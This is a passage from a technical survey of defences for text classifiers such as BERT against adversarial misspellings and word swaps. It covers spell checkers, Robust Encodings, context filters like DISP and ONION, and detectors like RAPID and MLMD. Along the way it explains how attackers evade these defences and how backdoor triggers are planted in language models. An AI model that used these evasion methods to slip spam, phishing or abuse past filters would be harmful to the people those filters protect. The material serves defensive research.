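Pruthi and colleagues also measured how often each version got a word wrong when nearly every longer word in a review contained an error. The version with the broader model got 6.9% of words wrong, and the version with the neutral word got 10.6% wrong. Yet the neutral word gave slightly better protection, with 75.0% accuracy after one edit, compared with 73.0% for the broader model.

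Their explanation is the same as for BERT's weakness to misspellings: an attacker who can produce more distinct inputs is more likely to find one that fools the classifier. Their measure of this is sensitivity:

sensitivity = average over all texts of (number of distinct inputs that reach the classifier / number of altered versions tried)

Suppose an attacker tries ten edits of "beautiful", and the recognizer turns seven of them into "beautiful", two into "bountiful" and one into "dutiful". The ten edits produce three distinct outputs, so the sensitivity is 3/10, or 0.3. It would be 0.1 if all ten came out as "beautiful", but also if all ten came out as "a". Sensitivity doesn't measure whether the output is right, so a good recognizer needs both low sensitivity and a low error rate.

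| Unknown words | Words wrong | Sensitivity, BERT | BERT after one edit | Sensitivity, word-level | Word-level after one edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on | 10.2% | 0.303 | 68.0% | 0.113 | 63.2% |
| Broader model | 6.9% | 0.147 | 73.0% | 0.131 | 59.6% |
| Neutral word | 10.6% | 0.113 | 75.0% | 0.113 | 63.2% |

The two-point gap between the broader model and the neutral word is weak evidence by itself, and it shrinks to half a point after two edits. Comparing passing words on with using the neutral word gives stronger evidence, because their error rates are almost equal but BERT's accuracy differs by seven points. The word-level classifier turns every unfamiliar string into the same unknown token anyway, so these two methods have equal sensitivity and give it equal protection. The broader model makes the fewest errors, but it has the highest sensitivity with this classifier and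 protects it least.

Correcting the spelling first can make a classifier less accurate under attack. After one edit, the word-level classifier's accuracy was 55.8% with the spell checker After the Deadline correcting its input, compared with 58.6% with no defence. Without a spell checker, an attacker can usually only turn a word into the unknown token, whereas a checker lets the attacker look for a misspelling that it "corrects" into a harmful real word.

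### The cost on ordinary text

On film reviews, the recognizer that replaced unknown words with the neutral word "a" lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered text by two points. In paraphrase detection, where the classifier decides whether two sentences mean the same, it lowered accuracy from 89% to 84% on 200 pairs because it replaced correctly spelled names that weren't in its vocabulary. Names have little bearing on whether a review is favourable, but two sentences that differ only in a company's name become identical if both names are replaced with "a". Leaving unknown words unchanged avoided this loss and still gave 84.5% accuracy after one edit.

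Correction can also remove useful evidence. In the email collection that Gao and colleagues used, 70% of the unknown tokens were in spam. They point out that a message with a deliberately disguised word looks like any other message once the corrector has fixed the word.

A larger test on email gave mixed results. In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025) trained 15 phishing detectors with and without a spelling corrector and a program that separates words run together. They tested the detectors on 26,949 emails, mostly from later periods than the training emails. They conclude that the extra steps consistently helped, but F1 rose for nine detectors and fell for six.

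Correcting the spelling improved all five detectors that counted whole words, probably because it merges different spellings of the same word. But the F1 of the best detector overall, which used embeddings, fell from 86.6% to 84.4%. That detector caught 93.1% of the phishing emails instead of 90.1%, but its precision fell from 83.4% to 77.2%. Its false-positive rate, calculated from these figures, rose from about 3.6% to 5.5%, so it wrongly flagged roughly 430 more of the 22,458 legitimate emails.

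### One code for several spellings

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) groups words with similar spellings and gives the classifier only a code for each word's group, instead of guessing the intended word. If a word and all its misspellings have the same code, no misspelling of that word can change the prediction.

The method starts with 100,000 common words and links any two that can produce the same string through one inner edit. "At" and "aunt" are linked because adding "u" to "at" and deleting "n" from "aunt" both give "aut". The simplest version puts all directly or indirectly linked words in one group. This gives the most stable codes, but long chains of links can join words that share no misspelling, such as "at" and "about", so the classifier can no longer tell them apart.

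Jones and colleagues therefore also built a version that balances two goals:

stability = −Σ frequency of w × number of codes that misspellings of w can produce

fidelity = −Σ frequency of w × ‖v(w) − μ(w)‖²

Here v(w) is a list with a 1 in the position for word w and 0 everywhere else, and μ(w) is the average of these lists over w's group, weighted by frequency. Fidelity falls most when a group contains several common words. If two words make up shares p and 1 − p of a group's occurrences, the average loss per occurrence is 2p(1 − p). This is 0.5 for two equally common words but only about 0.02 if one is 99 times as common as the other, so merging a rare word with a common one reduces fidelity only slightly.

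The program starts with every word in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger most improves 0.3 × fidelity + 0.7 × stability, until no merger improves it. Each group's code is its most common word, so that BERT can still use what it learned from ordinary text. A misspelling gets the code of the most common word it could have come from.

Jones and colleagues let the attacker make one inner edit to every word in a text. Even "the movie was miserable" then has over 431 million altered versions, but most of these produce the same few codes. For 66% of the short film reviews, all permitted versions had identical codes. Because there were so few distinct outcomes, it was practical to check them all, so the results for the codes are exact. The other systems were tested with only a limited search, so their true accuracy could be lower. The table gives averages over six classification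 tasks.

| System | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% |
| BERT trained on random typos | 83.1% | 12.2% |
| BERT with word recognizer | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| BERT with all linked words grouped | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| BERT with balanced groups | 76.1% | 71.3% |

The balanced groups gave twice the recognizer's accuracy under attack but lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered text by ten points. On film reviews, BERT alone scored 93.8% without an attack and 8.7% with one, while BERT with the balanced groups scored 83.1% and 80.7%. If all errors matter equally, the groups are worth using only when attackers have altered more than about 13% of the texts.

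### Edits outside the rules

Both defences assume that the attacker edits each word at most once and leaves its first and last letters alone. They were effective only when the attacker kept to these limits. When *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) tested them without the limits, an attack program called Charmer succeeded every time.

Their designs help explain why. The recognizer relies heavily on the outer letters and was never trained on words with those letters changed. Robust Encodings gives a single "unknown" code to any string that is more than one inner edit from every word on its list, so an attacker can effectively delete "beautiful" by writing "eautiful", which most readers would still recognize.

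### Language models as correctors

A language model is trained on far more text than these recognizers, so it might correct spelling better. Moffett and Dhingra trained a ByT5 model to restore disguised words. It recovered most of the performance a moderation model had lost, but only for the kinds of disguise it was trained on. More recent results are mixed.

*Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025) tested language models on classification tasks with altered instructions. Having the model clean up the instructions first worked better on average than the other methods compared. This suggests that language models can repair such errors, but the errors were in the instructions, not in texts that an attacker wanted to get past a classifier.

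*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested a separate repair step on mathematical problems and yes-or-no reading questions with swapped letters. The detector looked for signs such as rare words and words to which a small language model assigned low probability. It found the altered words fairly well, with an F1 of 0.77 to 0.81, but the repairs produced no significant improvement in any of the eight combinations of model and task, and significant harm in one. Each combination had only 100 questions, so the test could have missed a small benefit.

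### Real words pass the check

Look-alike words, such as "beast" for "best", pass any dictionary check because they are real words. Context-aware checkers can do better in principle, but Microsoft's corrected fewer than 10% of the real words that TextBugger substituted. Those words had similar embeddings to the originals rather than similar spellings, but they also pass a dictionary check. Li and colleagues note that attackers could respond to spell checking by using more words of this kind.

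Correctors can also create look-alike words, for example by turning "bst" into "bust" instead of "best". Jones and colleagues say such wrong guesses are one reason correctors fail to protect classifiers.

The word recognizer predicts every word, even one that is already a real word, so it could change "beast" back to "best" if the context suggested it. It could also make that change in a review of a monster film, where "beast" was correct. Pruthi and colleagues don't separate real words from non-words in their error rates, so the rates don't show how often either happens.

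Robust Encodings protects against some look-alike words, because its permitted edits include those that produce real words. "Beast" and "bust" are each one inner edit from "best", so all three share a code when the method groups all linked words. Writing "beast" for "best" then has no effect on the classifier, but that word also no longer helps it distinguish a review that calls a film "the best" from one that calls it "a bust".

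## Flagging words that do not fit their context

A reader can tell that the last word of "Old-form moviemaking at its beast" doesn't belong, even though it is spelled correctly. In 2018, Song and Shmatikov considered whether a program could do the same for the output of text recognition software such as Tesseract. They knew of no automated system that could check whether a text "makes sense", and paying people to check would defeat the purpose of automatic recognition. Their altered texts mostly read like normal English with an occasional awkward word, so a checker would have to flag single words that were out of context. They expected such a checker to raise false alarms and to be open to attack itself.

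Some of their changes leave no out-of-context words for a filter to flag. In one email, they moved a dinner from "Tuesday, May 19" to "Thursday, May 21", so the day of the week still matches the date, and changed a visit from 5 minutes to 50.

A context filter flags words that fit badly with the surrounding words, and often replaces them, before the text reaches the classifier. Researchers have built several such filters.

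### Scoring a word

A masked language model such as BERT can hide a word and give every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the gap. The usual measure of context fit is the negative logarithm of the probability of the word that is actually there:

score of word w = −log₂ P(w | the rest of the sentence)

A word with a probability of 1/2 scores 1, a word with a probability of 1/4 scores 2, and each further halving adds 1, so a high score means a poor fit. The probabilities below are invented.

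| Last word of "Old-form moviemaking at its …" | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| best | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| finest | 0.05 | 4.3 |
| worst | 0.04 | 4.6 |
| beast | 0.00002 | 15.6 |

The filter flags every word that scores above a chosen threshold. Any threshold between 5 and 15 would flag "beast" here and pass the other three words. "Worst" passes even though it reverses the opinion, because the score measures whether a word is plausible, not whether the author wrote it.

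Many unaltered words are also implausible, so a lower threshold catches more altered words but also flags more unaltered ones. The values in the first three columns of the next table are invented, and the last two columns are calculated from the third. If a filter wrongly flags a share q of words and its errors are independent, it flags at least one word in a share 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ of unaltered texts with n words. The text lengths are the averages for the short and long film reviews that Zhou and colleagues used.

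| Threshold | Altered words flagged | Unaltered words flagged | Unaltered 19-word reviews flagged | Unaltered 262-word reviews flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 90% | 3% | 44% | almost 100% |
| 12 | 70% | 0.5% | 9% | 73% |
| 16 | 40% | 0.05% | 1% | 12% |

A filter that is wrong about one word in 200 would still flag most long reviews. At the highest threshold, it wrongly flags few texts but misses "beast".

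Developers can choose a threshold based on the false-positive rate they are willing to accept. *RAP* (2021), a study of defences against planted words, chose thresholds that rejected 0.5%, 1%, 3% or 5% of the unaltered training texts. It then measured the rate again on new texts, which is necessary because a threshold tuned on one set of texts may reject a different share of another.

### DISP

Zhou and colleagues built a filter called DISP that learns from examples to recognize altered words, rather than using a fixed formula for context fit. It works in three steps.

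A first model, the discriminator, marks each token as altered or unaltered. BERT reads the whole text and produces a list of numbers Tᵢ for token i that reflects both the token and its neighbours. The discriminator then computes a score for each of the two answers c and picks the higher one:

score for answer c = w_c · Tᵢ + b_c

The discriminator learns the weights w_c and b_c from texts in which a program has altered random letters and words. Because the list also reflects the token itself, the discriminator can learn to recognize the odd fragments of a misspelled word as well as words that do not fit their context.

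A second model hides each flagged token and estimates the missing word's embedding from the two tokens on either side. Zhou and colleagues estimate an embedding rather than the exact word because a word of similar meaning should be enough for the classifier. They also argue that predicting exact words takes more training data than is often available.

In the last step, DISP looks for a real word whose embedding is close to the estimate. Comparing the estimate with every word in a large vocabulary would be slow, so DISP links similar words in a network and moves from neighbour to neighbour towards the estimate. The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. DISP then passes the repaired text to the classifier, which needs no retraining.

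Zhou and colleagues compared the discriminator with a spell checker. The table gives F1 for finding the altered words in short film reviews.

| Change | DISP | Spell checker |
|---|---|---|
| Letter inserted | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| Letter deleted | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Random word | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| Word with a similar embedding | 0.51 | 0.15 |

The spell checker found slightly more of the inserted letters than DISP did (94% compared with 89%), but about half of the words it changed had not been altered. It was nearly useless against whole-word replacements. DISP found random words more easily than words with similar embeddings, presumably because a random word is usually further from what a reader would expect in the sentence.

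On long reviews, DISP's overall recall fell from 77% to 42%. Zhou and colleagues don't report a false-positive rate, but their figures allow an estimate if each review contained one altered word. In that case, DISP wrongly flagged about one unaltered word in 120 in short reviews and one in 1,300 in long ones. The discriminator evidently flagged words much less readily in long reviews. This is a sensible result of training, since an altered word is much rarer among 262 words than among 19, but it also led DISP to miss more altered words. On the same assumption, the spell checker wrongly changed about 21 words per long review.

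### What the repairs achieved

The next table shows BERT's accuracy on short reviews, in per cent. The last column averages over all five kinds of change.

| Defence | Unaltered | Letter inserted | Random word | Similar embedding | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 65.0 | 53.9 | 65.6 | 63.5 |
| Spell checker | 91.7 | 90.8 | 59.9 | 70.0 | 78.2 |
| DISP | 92.3 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 77.8 | 80.8 |
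| Spell checker, then DISP | 92.0 | 91.3 | 77.8 | 78.5 | 85.0 |

The spell checker protected the classifier against inserted letters better than DISP did, although its F1 for detecting them was much lower. When it recognizes a misspelling, it can usually restore the exact word from the remaining letters. DISP instead hides the whole word and guesses it from four neighbouring words. The spell checker also made many unnecessary corrections, but these apparently did little harm, since accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by less than a point.

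To measure how much accuracy DISP lost to poor guesses, Zhou and colleagues replaced each flagged word with the true original. Accuracy rose from 80.8% to 84.3%. Poor guesses therefore account for 3.5 of the 11.5 points between DISP's accuracy and the accuracy on unaltered reviews, and altered words that the discriminator missed account for most of the rest.

On long reviews, DISP raised accuracy from 85.7% to 93.1%, close to the 94.3% on unaltered text, even though it found fewer than half of the altered words. Most of the alterations it missed must not have flipped the label. Adding the spell checker lowered accuracy to 90.9%, as expected, since it changes so many correct words.

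In the printed examples, some of DISP's guesses succeed and others fail. In "Mr. Tsai is a very orignal artist", it replaced the misspelling with "imaginative", which keeps the praise. It also turned "bet" back into "best" in the line about old-form moviemaking. But in "My reaction in a word: disapponitment", it replaced the last word with "that", and the classifier changed its answer from negative to positive. In "a painfulily funtny ode to gbad behavior", it replaced the misspellings with "painfully", "silly" and "one", and the classifier changed its answer from positive to negative.

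The "disapponitment" case points to a general limit on repairing words from context. "My reaction in a word" fits praise and criticism equally well, so only the missing word expresses the opinion. If the context had already revealed the opinion, losing the word would have had little effect on the classification. A filter that ignores a word's letters is therefore least able to recover the word when the classification depends on it most.

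Guessing by embedding is also risky, because opposites such as "fast" and "slow" often have similar embeddings. In Song and Shmatikov's email about troops in Afghanistan, the four words around the altered one are "to substantially" and "the numbers", which fit "increase" and "decrease" equally well. A filter that flagged the altered word might therefore still choose the wrong replacement.

DISP transferred well between two collections of reviews. When Zhou and colleagues trained it on long reviews and used it on short ones, accuracy under attack was 80.1%, less than a percentage point lower than before. But both collections contain film reviews, so this is weak evidence of how a filter trained on reviews would handle email.

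Other teams later got less favourable results. In *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022) tested DISP against TextFooler, an attack program that replaces words with supposed synonyms. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent.

| Texts | Unaltered, no defence | Unaltered, DISP | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, DISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
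| Short film reviews, first collection | 92.6 | 91.1 | 36.2 | 69.9 |
| Short film reviews, second collection | 86.2 | 82.0 | 16.9 | 42.2 |
| Long film reviews | 92.4 | 91.7 | 12.4 | 82.0 |
| Sentence pairs | 84.0 | 76.3 | 11.3 | 35.1 |

DISP still helped in every case, but it lowered the score on unaltered sentence pairs by nearly eight points. Replacing a single word with a near neighbour can change whether one sentence follows from another, while in a review, another word with the same tone is usually good enough.

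In *The Best Defense is Attack*, Yang and Li (2023) report that DISP detected only 37% to 39% of short reviews altered by three attack programs. All three programs replaced whole words, the kind of change that was also hardest for DISP to detect in its original test. Yang and Li compared DISP with their own detector, which had an advantage because it was trained on texts from the same three programs.

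### Deleting a word and measuring fluency

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020) designed the ONION filter for a different threat, backdoor attacks. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with a model's training so that a secret trigger, often a rare or meaningless word, later makes the model give an answer the attacker chose. The model behaves normally on texts without the trigger. The attacker typically adds the trigger word to an otherwise ordinary sentence, where it stands out.

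ONION removes each word in turn and checks whether the text becomes more fluent. It measures fluency by perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average score per word, with each word scored on the words before it. As *MSDT* (2022) sets out the method, the suspicion score of word i is

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

where p₀ is the perplexity of the whole sentence and pᵢ its perplexity without the word. Suppose that a sentence with the nonsense word "cf" has an average score of 8, and that the average is 7 without it. The perplexity falls from 2⁸ = 256 to 2⁷ = 128, so "cf" has a suspicion score of 128. ONION deletes words whose suspicion score is above a threshold.

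*MSDT* gives the range of thresholds as −100 to 0. With a negative threshold, ONION can delete a word even if the sentence becomes somewhat less fluent without it, so the choice of threshold matters for ordinary text. *WeDef* (2022) set aside some correctly labelled texts just to tune the threshold. Someone who has downloaded a model and doesn't know whether anyone has tampered with it may not have such texts.

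ONION usually uses the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters, according to *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022). GPT-2 scores a word only from the words before it, while the masked language model in the *MSDT* variant can use the words on both sides. ONION has to score the full text and then score it again with each word removed, so a review of 262 words needs 263 calculations. DISP's discriminator can check every word in a single calculation if the text fits into BERT's input.

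Deleting a word works well if the attacker inserted it, because this restores the original sentence, but it works less well if the attacker replaced another word with it. Removing "beast" leaves "Old-form moviemaking at its", which is not much more fluent than the altered line and no longer contains any praise. Zhou and colleagues chose to replace words instead of deleting them because a broken sentence can itself mislead the classifier.

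ONION has trouble even with some planted triggers. In *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023), it missed far more altered texts than it caught when the attack preserved sentence structure. *Probe before You Talk* (2025), which still uses ONION for comparison, notes that deleting single words doesn't work against a trigger made of several words. Removing one word leaves the rest of the trigger in place, and what remains may be even less fluent than the whole phrase.

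*WeDef* also describes BFClass, a filter that uses ELECTRA to look for trigger words. ELECTRA is a language model trained to detect which words in a text another model has replaced, so the replacements it learned from fit their context reasonably well. BFClass also checks whether removing a suspicious word changes the classifier's answer.

### Combining context with spelling

*BERT-Defense* (2021) describes a filter that uses both spelling and context to estimate which word the writer intended. It uses edit distance to estimate how likely each dictionary word is to be the intended one, and BERT to estimate how well each candidate fits the sentence.

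A simple way to combine such evidence is Bayes' rule:

P(intended word | written word, context) ∝ P(intended word | context) × P(written word | intended word)

The symbol ∝ means that the products must still be divided by their total. Here are invented figures for the written word "beast" in the review line.

| Intended word | Probability from context | Probability of writing "beast" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
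| best | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| beast | 0.00002 | 0.99 | 0.00002 |
| finest | 0.05 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

"Best" receives about 97% of the total, so the filter would restore it. In "the hero finally slays the beast", "beast" fits the context better, so the filter would leave it unchanged. DISP's repair step ignores the letters of the word it replaces, so it would be more likely to choose "finest" in the review line or "dragon" in the hero sentence. The letters of a look-alike word are useful evidence because the intended word is, by definition, only an edit or two away.

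Combining the two sources doesn't help when the new word fits as well as the old one. If "I am glad that" is changed to "I am sad that", "sad" is plausible and needs no typo to explain it, so the filter should keep it.

*BERT-Defense* reports that its filter substantially outperformed both a spell checker and Pruthi and colleagues' word recognizer on a broad set of misspellings and disguised characters. The filter had no training on particular kinds of error, while the recognizer was trained on edits much like some of those in the test. The filter also did about as well as crowd workers who had seen three examples. These attacks mostly damage the spelling of a word, so the results don't show how often the filter would recover the original word when someone had replaced it with another real word.

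### Detectors that judge the whole text

A detector can also label a whole text as altered or unaltered, without identifying which words were changed. Wang and colleagues trained BERT to do this on texts from four attack programs: DeepWordBug, which changes letters; TextFooler; BertAttack, which replaces words with BERT's predictions; and SCPN, which rephrases whole sentences.

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of training examples. With 100 altered texts, a detector for DeepWordBug was 95.0% accurate, while one for TextFooler was only 74.6% accurate. Guessing would score 50%. The DeepWordBug detector improved little with more examples, but the TextFooler detector kept improving until it had about 4,000. They suggest that DeepWordBug's misspellings are easy to learn because they produce strings outside the vocabulary, while TextFooler's word replacements can be detected only through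 grammar or meaning.

After full training, detectors for TextFooler reached between 84.5% and 93.0%, depending on the texts. Word changes are therefore harder to learn, but they can be detected. A filter needs thousands of examples, made with an attack program that resembles the real attacker's.

A single detector trained on texts from all four programs also recognized texts from programs that were not in its training data. On short reviews, its accuracy was about 96% for TextBugger, which mostly misspells words, and 87% to 88% for Alzantot, which replaces them. On long reviews, it detected 88% of the texts from TextBugger and 71% of those from Alzantot.

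The detector picks up errors that simpler checks miss. When an attack changed "couldn't have done any better" to "couldn't have done any best", a grammar checker found no new error, but the detector gave the sentence a 97.6% probability of being altered. Nearly all of its probabilities are below 10% or above 90%, so moving the threshold between these values would change few results and do little to reduce false alarms.

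Yang and Li built their detector, part of a system called RAPID, into the classifier itself. They trained one network for both tasks, with texts from the attack programs PWWS, TextFooler and BAE. The training minimizes the sum of three losses:

L = L(classifying unaltered texts) + L(detecting altered texts) + L(classifying altered texts)

plus a small penalty on large weights. The detector adds almost no work when the system is running, because the network has to read the text anyway. Yang and Li report a false-positive rate of about 2%.

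When RAPID flags a text, it treats the classifier's label as wrong and uses PWWS to attack the text again until the label changes. It does this three times and takes the label of the version that most resembles the other two. For film and product reviews, this gave the correct label for about 99% of the altered texts that the detector had identified. Those reviews have only two labels, however, so changing a wrong one always produces the right one. The result for ten topics, between 92% and 96%, is better evidence that the method works. After a false alarm, the same procedure would tend to replace a correct label with a wrong one.

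### Innocent words that fit badly

Context filters assume that altered words fit badly and unaltered words fit well, but names can be hard to predict even when unaltered. In Song and Shmatikov's film review, the only earlier word that would help a model predict the actor's surname, "Auteuil", is his first name, Daniel. Slang, technical terms and unusual jokes cause the same problem, particularly if the language model was trained mostly on edited text. Such words are common on social media, but nearly all the tests above used reviews, news or sentence pairs.

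Short texts are difficult because they contain little context. Wang and colleagues don't list false-positive rates for their general detector, but the rates can be calculated from its precision and recall because each test had equal numbers of altered and unaltered texts. The rate was between 2% and 3% on reviews averaging 215 words, and about 13% on sentence pairs averaging 11 words. Length may not be the only reason for the difference, because the two tasks also differ in subject and style.

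Short reviews are also difficult for detectors that don't measure context fit. *TREATED* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2021), which compares the outputs of several related classifiers, wrongly flagged about 20% of unaltered short reviews.

A filter that replaces the words it flags can make an unusual text look typical. An abuse filter might replace a newly coined insult with a more common word, because new insults are hard to predict. Flagging such a text for a human moderator would be safer than rewriting it, but moderators have limited time.

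### Altered words that fit well

The filter can miss an altered word that suits its sentence. An attack program can use a masked language model to generate replacements to which the same kind of model assigns a high probability. If the filter flags words with an improbability score of 10 or more, for example, an attacker only has to choose replacements that score lower.

Song and Shmatikov suggested that an attacker who replaces words with their opposites use a language model to reject changes that produce nonsense, such as changing "They carelessly fired the barn" to "They carelessly hired the barn." They intended this to keep the text believable for human readers, but it would also help against a context filter.

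The evidence on how well such replacements avoid detection is mixed. The table gives RAPID's detection accuracy in per cent for altered texts.

| Attack program | What it changes | Used in training | Short film reviews | Product reviews | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | Words, using WordNet | Yes | 94.0 | 97.3 | 90.1 |
| TextFooler | Words, using supposed synonyms | Yes | 94.0 | 93.9 | 90.3 |
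| BAE | Words, using BERT | Yes | 79.0 | 80.6 | 57.6 |
| DeepWordBug | Letters | No | 95.4 | 87.0 | 72.7 |
| CLARE | Words, using a masked language model | No | 62.5 | 60.4 | 62.8 |

RAPID was weakest against BAE and CLARE, the two programs that use masked language models. Unfamiliarity can't explain the result for BAE, because RAPID had trained on texts from BAE. It had not trained on texts from CLARE or DeepWordBug, but it detected those from DeepWordBug more often in all three collections.

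Yang and Li attribute the low results on news to BERT's original training, which included no news articles. When they used DeBERTa, a newer language model, detection of BAE's changes to news items rose from 57.6% to 90.2%, which supports their explanation. On film and product reviews, detection of BAE rose by only about two points.

Wang and colleagues found no such weakness. Their detectors were 84% to 90% accurate against BertAttack on short reviews and sentence pairs, about the same as against TextFooler. One of their examples suggests why. BertAttack changed "the film's easygoing blend of comedy and romance" in a review to "the film's its straight hybrid of satire and - defaulted".

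A language model suggested each of these replacements, but the result is hardly fluent. An attack program chooses a suggestion that misleads the classifier, which may be much less probable than the model's top suggestion. It may also need several replacements, and each one changes the context for the others. An attacker who needs to change only one word has a better chance of finding a replacement that fits.

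### Where look-alike words fall

Look-alike words probably vary more in how well they fit their context than the other replacements do. Spelling is a poor guide to whether a word suits a sentence, so a look-alike chosen without regard to context should often stand out about as much as a random word. Examples are "beast" after "at its" and "too" in "the best too the Swashbucklers", which is simplified from Tesseract's output for the altered film review. DISP's F1 score of 0.73 for random words may roughly indicate how well a filter would find such look-alikes.

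Other replacement words fit their context, such as "sad" for "glad", "decrease" for "increase" and "now" for "not", because each is the same part of speech as the original or can take the same place in a sentence. These should be at least as hard to find as words with similar embeddings, for which DISP's F1 was 0.51.

None of these studies measured look-alike words separately. Real words were probably rare among the letter changes in Zhou and colleagues' test, although their printed examples, "beast", "bet" and "bets", are all real words. The high F1 for letter changes therefore may not apply to look-alikes. If about 4% of the inserted-letter changes produced real words, as they do for "best", missing every look-alike would have lowered DISP's recall for inserted letters by at most four points compared with catching them all.

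The problem is older than research on adversarial attacks. Zhou and colleagues cite a 1991 paper on correcting spelling by context and a 2009 paper on typing errors that produce real words. A typist who writes "form" for "from" does so by accident, so the wrong word often doesn't fit the sentence and can be noticed. But an attacker can try every real word within two edits and keep one that changes the label and still fits the sentence.

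## Checking whether the prediction survives replacing a word

A context filter flags words that fit their sentence badly, even harmless ones, and misses altered words that fit well. A stability test instead replaces words in the text and checks whether the classifier's label changes.

The two defences can disagree about the same word. If "sad" replaces "glad" in "I am glad that", a context filter should pass it, but a stability test may flag the text if the label changes when another plausible word replaces "sad". The filter may flag an unusual surname such as "Auteuil", but the stability test should pass it, because replacing the name with another surname should leave a review's label unchanged.

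### Hiding each word in turn

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection*, describe a stability test called MLMD. It chooses its replacements with a masked language model, normally RoBERTa, and works in four steps:

1. Hide one word and take the language model's k most probable guesses for it. The usual value of k is 3.
2. Put each guess in the gap and classify the resulting text.
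3. Repeat this for each of the n words in the text.
4. Compute the share of answers that differ from the original label.

score = number of changed answers / (n × k)

The detector flags the text if the score is above a threshold. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, uses this form of the score. The 2023 version instead counts the answers that stay the same, which gives equivalent information.

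Suppose that a classifier labels "Old-form moviemaking at its beast" negative. The guesses and answers below are invented.

| Hidden word | Three guesses | Answers that change to "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Old-form | classic, modern, great | 2 |
| moviemaking | filmmaking, comedy, acting | 0 |
| at | at, in, with | 0 |
| its | its, the, his | 0 |
| beast | best, finest, worst | 2 |

Four of the 15 answers change, so the score is 4/15, or 0.27. The classifier labels the unaltered line positive. The guesses for its last word are the same as in the altered line, because that word is hidden from the language model. "Best" and "finest" keep the label, and "worst" changes it. If no other guess changes the label, the score is 1/15, or 0.07, and any threshold between the two scores would then flag only the altered line.

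Half of the label changes in the altered line come from replacing "Old-form", which nobody altered. If "beast" has made the line only slightly negative, replacing another word with a kind one is enough to make it positive again. The score therefore shows that a label is easily changed, but unlike a context filter, it doesn't identify the altered word.

### How well it found altered texts

Zhang and colleagues tested MLMD on news items (43 words on average), long film reviews (215) and short film reviews (20). They used four classifiers: BERT, its smaller relative ALBERT, and two older kinds of neural network, one convolutional and one recurrent. The altered texts came from PWWS and TextFooler, which replace words, and from TextBugger and DeepWordBug, which mostly damage spelling. Each of the 48 combinations of text type, classifier and attack had 500 unaltered and 500 altered texts. In the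 2025 study, they chose the threshold that gave the best F1. They don't describe a separate set of texts for choosing it, so the scores may be slightly too high.

The table shows MLMD's F1 for four combinations of texts and classifier, from Zhang and colleagues' 2025 study.

| Texts and classifier | PWWS | TextFooler | TextBugger | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, BERT | 0.961 | 0.985 | 0.950 | 0.940 |
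| Long reviews, BERT | 0.945 | 0.947 | 0.956 | 0.936 |
| Short reviews, BERT | 0.848 | 0.879 | 0.855 | 0.839 |
| Short reviews, recurrent network | 0.809 | 0.843 | 0.843 | 0.805 |

The last row contains the lowest scores of all 48 combinations. They are less impressive than they look, because a detector that flagged every text would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.67.

The false-positive rate is more informative. Zhang and colleagues don't report it, but it can be calculated from accuracy and F1 when there are equal numbers of altered and unaltered texts. For PWWS and the recurrent network, accuracy was 77.8%, or 222 errors in 1,000 texts. An F1 of 0.809 then implies that the detector found about 470 of the 500 altered texts and missed 30. The other 192 errors were false alarms on the 500 unaltered texts, a false-positive rate of about 38%.

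The same calculation gives about 30% for DeepWordBug with that classifier. For BERT on news, it gives about 5% for TextBugger and between 9% and 10% for DeepWordBug. These estimates depend on the printed figures being exact, and at least one of those figures is slightly off, because the F1 of 0.985 for TextFooler on news is slightly higher than is possible with the reported accuracy of 98.3%.

A better language model improved the detector somewhat. On short reviews altered by TextFooler to fool BERT, the detector's accuracy was 84.0% when BERT supplied the guesses and 86.8% when RoBERTa did. Training RoBERTa further on unlabelled news and film reviews raised F1 by another 1.5 points on average. An operator with plenty of ordinary text from its own users could therefore probably improve the detector by training the language model on that text, without having to label it.

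### Why misspellings were somewhat harder to detect

With BERT on news, the detector made 62 errors for DeepWordBug, 41 for PWWS and 17 for TextFooler. Zhang and colleagues explain that TextFooler's changes are easy to detect because it replaces words with others that have similar embeddings. The altered text therefore stays close to the decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one label to another, and a small further change can switch the label back.

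They give no reason for the lower scores on misspellings, but two seem likely. A misspelling can turn a word into an unknown token or into fragments that mean something else, which may push a text further past the boundary than a word with a similar embedding would. Misspellings also make it harder for the language model to predict a hidden word, because the other misspelled words are still in the text and provide less context than the correct words would.

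The pattern varies by dataset and classifier. On long reviews with BERT, TextBugger's changes were the easiest of the four to detect. DeepWordBug's were the hardest in every row of the table, but on short reviews with the recurrent network they were barely harder to detect than PWWS's.

### What the test costs

An ordinary classifier runs once per text. For a text of n words with k guesses per word, MLMD calls the language model n times and the classifier n × k times. A 200-word text with three guesses per word therefore takes 200 language-model calls and 600 classifier calls. Running several copies of the classifier in parallel would shorten the wait but would not reduce the total computation.

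Most of this work contributes little to the result. In the 2025 study, Zhang and colleagues examined news items that TextFooler had altered to fool BERT, together with the originals. For about 46% of the words, none of the three guesses changed the label, and for about 70%, at most one did. Leaving out every word for which at most one guess changed the label lowered F1 by no more than 0.9 points in all 48 combinations. But this requires knowing in advance which guesses change the label, so it saves no work in practice.

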